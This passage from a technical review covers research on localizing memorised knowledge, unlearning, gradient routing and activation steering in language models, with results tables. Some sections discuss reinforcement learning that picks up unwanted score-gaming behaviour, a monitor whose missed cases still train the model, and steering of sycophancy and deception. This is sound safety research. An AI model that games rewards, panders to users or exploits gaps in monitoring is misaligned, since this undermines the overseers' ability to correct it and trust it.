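The researchers chose the location in both planting experiments, but ordinary training may not concentrate knowledge in the same way. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a dense model, which uses all its weights on every input, may not store memories in very specific places. An earlier study compared planted text with text that models had memorised during normal pretraining.

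Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted one sentence about a new topic in each copy of a model, in a random 0.1% of its value vectors. They then tested whether five localization methods could find the corresponding neurons. The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons to switch off together. When allowed to select 0.5% of the neurons, it found more than 80% of the correct ones in three of the four models.

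The location of naturally memorised text in a model is unknown, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. The table shows the change in token accuracy, in percentage points, after they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B. Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.

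| Neurons switched off | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The located neurons matter, since switching off random ones had almost no effect. But no method erased the target text without also damaging the model's recall of other texts, and the more effective methods tended to do more damage. Sometimes the damage affected texts on the same subject. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also made the model worse at recalling other addresses. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several related texts.

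The memorised text was also spread through the model. Switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients from a single layer of GPT-2 XL erased less of the target text than switching off the same total number chosen from nearly every layer. The exception was layer 1, where switching off neurons also badly damaged the other texts.

LACUNA's forget and retain groups had no planted weights in common, so OracleGrad had an easier task than a method that has to separate one real address from another. OracleGrad's results suggest what might be possible when knowledge is concentrated and separate, but they don't establish how well unlearning at a located site would work in an ordinary model.

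### Entanglement with retained knowledge

Two bodies of knowledge are entangled when they share structure in the network, such as representations or parameters. Researchers have long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) by training six models on the same English Wikipedia text, with biology separated from other subjects to different degrees.

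Each model had 254 million parameters. In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They then used a procedure called selective gradient masking:

- Biology articles updated only the reserved parts.
- A random 10% of other articles ran with the reserved parts switched off, so the model learned to handle them without those parts.
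- The remaining articles updated everything as usual.

The six models were trained with this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps, and normally before that. The longer a model was trained with the procedure, the further apart its final-layer states for biology and non-biology text were on three measures. The largest change was between the 40% and 60% models.

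Wybitul and colleagues then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, without specifying which parts were reserved. They compared the damage to retained subjects once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage as the normally trained one. With the third, the normally trained model had about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated models, but the differences between models were within the margin of error.

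This is good evidence that a model's organisation affects how cleanly it can unlearn, since the training text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. It is harder to attribute the effect to entanglement alone, because the procedure also pushes biology into a small set of weights and, as the researchers acknowledge, may change other properties of the model. However, the unlearning methods were not given the location of biology in the model, so that information can't explain the effect.

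The result helps explain why finding the right weights may not be enough. If the weights that hold one address also help produce others, even a researcher who located them exactly could not remove that address without affecting the others. A patching score measures how much a component matters for the target fact, so the researcher would also have to measure how much it matters for the facts the model should keep.

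### Confining knowledge during training

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that when training has to include sensitive data, it may be better to confine what the model learns from it to weights chosen in advance. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Selective gradient masking is a later version. In its original use, researchers delete the reserved weights after training to remove the unwanted knowledge.

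This approach requires someone to identify the knowledge before training instead of finding it in the model afterwards. The labels are never complete. For example, articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that the classifier did not label. Gradient routing can partly make up for this through absorption, where unlabelled material on the same subject also comes to depend on the reserved parts of the model. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that this happened in their models, because articles on subjects close to biology diverged from the other retained articles even though the training treated both alike.

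*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea from knowledge to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task and may pick up unwanted ways of getting a high score. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two small trainable modules of equal size, the retain and forget adapters, to every MLP layer. When a monitor flags an attempt as bad, GRAFT stops that attempt from updating the retain adapter, so what the model learns from it goes into the forget adapter, which developers can later remove. An attempt that the monitor misses can still train the retain adapter.

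*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model after pretraining. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. The method adds target experts for the hazardous knowledge and continues training. Hazardous text updates only the target experts, while general text updates only the original ones and is never routed to the target experts. Both kinds of text update the router. The original experts should gradually lose the hazardous knowledge because their training no longer reinforces it. Developers can then remove the target experts.

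This procedure does not directly erase the old copy. The attention weights, the embeddings and the MLP blocks that every token uses stay frozen during the move, so any hazardous knowledge they hold will remain after the target experts are removed. A relearning test on the remaining model would show how much of that knowledge someone could recover.

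## Steering at the located site

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during a run without changing its weights, as in the truthfulness experiments by Li and colleagues. As with editing, the researcher has to choose a layer, and a localization result seems to show which one to use.

### Making a steering vector and choosing its layer

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applies a similar method, called contrastive activation addition, to the residual stream. To steer sycophancy, for example, you run the model on questions that each have two answers, one that panders to the user and one that doesn't. The steering vector v for a layer is the state at the pandering answer minus the state at the other answer, averaged over the questions. As the model answers a new question, you add αv at the same layer. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less so.

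One way to choose the layer is to use a localization result, much as Li and colleagues chose their attention heads by probing. Another is to steer at every layer and measure the effect on the model's answers, which takes more runs but measures steering directly. Raj tried every layer at strengths α = 1 and α = −1, for seven behaviours in four models, then tested more strengths in the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were 35–52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

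### The best layer for reading is often not the best for steering

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe reads the property most accurately. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to read emotion at each layer, steered at each layer in turn, and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the text the models wrote. The table gives the best layers and their depth as a fraction of the network.

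| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, about the same as a random vector. The paper reports a 26 times stronger effect in the middle layers, based on steering four layers together. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, though the confidence interval for that increase just included zero.

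Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer can develop the change into different text. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that steering needs both a readable property and enough remaining layers:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The two thresholds, θ and τ, were fitted separately for each model. The formula gave the right layer for Qwen, but was one layer off for Phi-4-Multimodal and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The Qwen and Phi-4-Multimodal results are weak support for the formula because two numbers were adjusted to fit each model.

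They also describe the best depth for steering, 0.48–0.74, as stable across architectures. The evidence for this is weak, because the range covers a quarter of the network and steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers had no clear effect. Many of the layers Raj selected were earlier than this range.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) also found that the best layers for detecting a behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B were not always the best for steering it. They matched for deception, where detection worked best at layer 12 and steering worked best in the block of layers 11–15. Detection worked best at layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 6–10 for both.

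They chose these blocks by how far steering shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement of a conversation, but a shift in that judgement may not change what the model writes. On new conversations, their strongest steering towards "high stakes" moved the judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, while the rating of the model's replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. The best layer to steer can therefore depend on which effect the researcher measures.

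### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* compares localization and steering for a single wrong token. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and wrote a minus sign where the rule requires a plus. The rest of its arithmetic was right, but the wrong sign led it to answer 323 instead of 83.

The researchers collected 3,253 worked solutions from five open models, some with a sign error and some correct. The problems were determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method whose formula includes a minus sign. They replayed each solution up to the sign and examined how the model chose between plus and minus. They used 1,000 solutions to choose the layers and the remaining 2,253 to test them.

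To find which layers determine the sign the model writes, they used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into token scores. At each layer, they subtracted the other sign's logit from the written sign's. In most errors, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then measured how much each MLP layer directly added to the difference and selected two or three late layers in each model.

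They steered along a direction d that raises the score of the minus sign and lowers that of the plus sign. At two layers in each model, they changed the MLP output as follows:

new output = output − α(output · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the output along d. Setting α = 3 reverses that part and doubles its size. The table shows how many errors had a late peak, and how often steering with α = 3 changed a written minus to a plus in the test errors.

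| Model | Determinants: late peak | Determinants: flipped | Integration: late peak | Integration: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) |

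All five models wrote the sign late, but steering success ranged from 4% to 93%. The highest figure comes from only 14 errors. With the first batch included, steering succeeded on 21 of 26 errors (81%), still far above Phi-4's result. Across all models and both batches, a random direction of the same size flipped one of 923 errors.

The researchers set numerical pass criteria for each model before scoring its test cases, and 23 of 29 predictions passed. Four of the six failures were near misses in Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. For Phi-4, the researchers correctly predicted that steering would flip at most 10% of errors. But they made that prediction after studying the first batch, so it doesn't show that they could have predicted the weak effect from the location alone.

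### Why Llama flipped and Phi-4 did not

Steering corrects a wrong sign only if it reduces that sign's logit lead by more than its original size. On integration by parts, the wrong sign led by an average of 14.6 logits in Llama, and steering reduced that lead by 20.7. In Phi-4, the lead averaged 22.0 logits, and steering reduced it by 15.1. Steering at Phi-4's located layers had an effect, but it was too small to change the answer.

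Phi-4 also writes the sign redundantly across about 15 late layers. On determinants, its median lead was 17.8 logits, and disabling the 15 layers with the largest direct contributions lowered the average lead by only 1.34 logits. In Llama, by contrast, removing the sign direction from five located layers cut the average lead on integration by parts from 14.6 to 7.5 logits.

This complicates the claim that the two models are equally well located. They are in the sense that the lead peaks late in both, but Phi-4 is poorly located if the term means that a few layers account for most of the effect. Four of the five models also had a late peak every time they did plain subtraction, so the peak isn't specific to these errors. Every model scored 70–100% on this measure, so the scores vary too little to predict much about differences in steering.

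### Fixed pushes and amplifiers

The located layers also work in different ways. Some, which the researchers call stamps, push towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing. Others, called amplifiers, strengthen the sign the model has already chosen. The two types differ when the model writes a plus. When Qwen wrote a plus in its determinant errors, layer 75 pushed towards minus by 0.72 logits on average, so it is a stamp. When Llama wrote a plus, layer 79 pushed towards plus by 2.99 logits, so it is an amplifier.

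Suppose a stamp always contributes +2 along the minus direction. Steering with α = 3 changes this to −4, which favours plus in every case. An amplifier contributes +2 when the model writes a minus and −2 when it writes a plus. Steering changes these to −4 and +4, so the amplifier now opposes the sign the model would otherwise write.

The results for errors where the model wrote a plus mostly fit this description. On determinants, steering flipped none of 104 such errors in Qwen but 29 of 68 in Llama.

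*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* concludes that stamps are easy to steer and amplifiers are hard to steer. Its results don't support that as a general rule. Llama has the clearest amplifier but also the highest flip rate in the table, and Qwen has the clearest stamp but flipped only 24–40% of the time. The distinction seems more useful for predicting side effects than steerability.

Those side effects were large. On determinants, the same steering turned 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs and 66 of Qwen's 159 into pluses. It changed none of the correct pluses in these two models, but in Mistral it also made 42 of 53 correct pluses wrong. The direction distinguishes minus from plus, not wrong from right, so using it throughout a calculation would introduce new errors. The scores also cover only the next sign, and at high strength, full solutions often ended without a usable answer.

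### What the sign study implies for patching

The researchers in this study located the site mainly by directly reading out each layer's contribution, so their results bear on patching by analogy. A readout can miss a component that acts through later layers, and it can assign a large contribution to one whose removal changes nothing. One attention head in Phi-4 had a larger direct contribution than any MLP layer, but disabling it had almost no effect when the researchers repeated the test.

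In a small patching experiment, replacing a late layer's state in an error run with the average state from correct runs corrected almost no errors, although steering at the located layers corrected many. We would expect this if the layers perform the same computation in both kinds of run and steering can still alter it.

### Steering a value that the model computes with

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied a case where they knew what should follow a steered state. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit whose value depended on the order of the moves. Two versions of the task used different rules for updating this bit.

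At the token where the model had written the bit, Shih and colleagues changed its internal value from, say, 1 to 0 while leaving the visible text at 1. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to 0. It did so 80% of the time in one task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a fixed answer. They call this kind of state a register.

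The register needed only one or two dimensions in both tasks, but the route that updated it was more spread out in one task than in the other. In one, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and cutting four connections together removed 68.7%.

Steering worked slightly better in the task with the spread-out route. This suggests that redundancy matters most when other components supply the same information independently, as in Phi-4. If many later components use the edited value, changing it once can be enough.

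### Steering can work where patching does nothing

The same researchers then tested function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. They gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and tried to restore the right answer in three ways. They measured each effect as a share of the gap between the shuffled and correct prompts, using 64 new prompts per model.

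| Change at one layer, at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

In Qwen, the vectors at their usual strength were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. A heatmap would show these sites as blank, yet steering there worked. The vectors evidently did not recreate the models' normal states there, so this may be another case of control through a route the models do not normally use.

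### Where patching and steering agree

Patching can nevertheless help build a vector that works. To make their function vectors, Shih and colleagues inserted the outputs of attention heads from correct prompts into shuffled ones and kept the heads that most improved the answer. They added up those heads' average outputs to get the vector, which steered both models once it was multiplied by 10 or 15. Patching identified heads whose outputs were useful for steering, but it didn't identify the right strength or layer.

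*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared patching and steering across 12 tasks in six models. Nadaf steered the models with function vectors, each the average difference between states from prompts with examples and states from prompts without them. To test patching, Nadaf moved states between runs steered with vectors from different prompt wordings and measured how much accuracy this restored.

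Steering and patching largely succeeded on the same tasks. Past tenses, plurals, antonyms and first letters were easy to steer, and patching at some layer fully restored accuracy on them in four or five of the six models. For reversing words and flipping sentiment, patching restored no accuracy at any layer in five models. Some of this overlap comes from the experiment's design, because both runs were already steered, so patching has no success to restore if the vector doesn't work for a task.

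The evidence that patching and steering work best at the same layers is less convincing. Nadaf reports substantial overlap, but in the instruction-tuned Llama model, patching worked best in layers 24–32, while the best steering layers averaged 5.2 for capital cities and 13.8 for past tenses. Patching a late layer can restore an answer that earlier layers have already produced, whereas steering may need those earlier layers to produce it.

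Whether the answer could be read from the model's states was also a poor guide to whether steering would work. Steering the base Llama model at layer 4 gave the right capital city 88% of the time, but the logit lens put the right answer among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Across all 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked without a readable answer in ten cases and failed despite a readable answer in only three.

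### What predicts success beyond location

Redundancy, the size of the lead and how other layers respond all affect whether steering works. Researchers can check the first two before choosing a steering strength.

Disabling the located layers together is a rough test of redundancy. In the sign study, it would have raised doubts about the layers located in Phi-4, where disabling five of them affected determinants less than disabling five random layers. But the test is not reliable enough to rule out a site. In Mistral, disabling the located layers lowered the lead by only about 0.3 logits on either task, yet steering flipped 34% of the errors on one task and 70% on the other.

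A small trial can estimate both the lead and the push, and show how many answers are within reach.

Other layers can also counteract the change. Qwen has late layers that push towards the correct sign, and the sign study suggests that this is why steering broke a smaller share of correct minus signs in Qwen than in Llama. This resistance was helpful here, but similar resistance could make an unwanted behaviour harder to change.

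### Testing a site

A patching result can suggest a layer to try, but the decision to steer there should rest on a direct test.

1. *Sweep the layers.* Use the planned vector and measure the behaviour that matters, such as what the model writes. Include the located site among the candidates. If the effect is spread over several layers, try steering them together.
2. *Measure the lead and the push.* Record how strongly the model prefers its original answer and how far steering moves that preference. If the push is large but the answer stays the same, the problem may be the size of the lead rather than the site.
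3. *Compare directions.* Use random vectors of the same length and vectors made from the same examples with the labels shuffled. Raj found an average gain of 0.124 for the real vectors and almost none for these controls. Include vectors for other tasks as well. In the Qwen test by Shih and colleagues, three related vectors worked at least as well as the intended one (0.61–0.67 against 0.54), while a random vector scored only 0.18.
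4. *Compare layers.* Add a vector of the same length at control layers. The sign study instead subtracted a multiple of what each layer already wrote along the direction. Its control layers wrote little there, so their near-zero effects were partly built in. As the truthfulness heads showed, a site needs to be compared with others that had an equally good chance to work.
5. *Measure the damage to correct answers.* Apply the same vector at the same strength to cases the model already gets right, and count how many it breaks. Separate the cases by answer, since an overall average could hide a vector that breaks every correct minus and no correct plus.
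6. *Fix the settings and test again.* Use new examples, free-form text and abilities that played no part in choosing the strength. Raj allowed a loss of at most 3 percentage points on three general benchmarks, and 40 of 55 steering settings passed on new data for both behaviour and those benchmarks. Across the settings chosen under that limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems left out of the selection, still fell by an average of 10.2 points.
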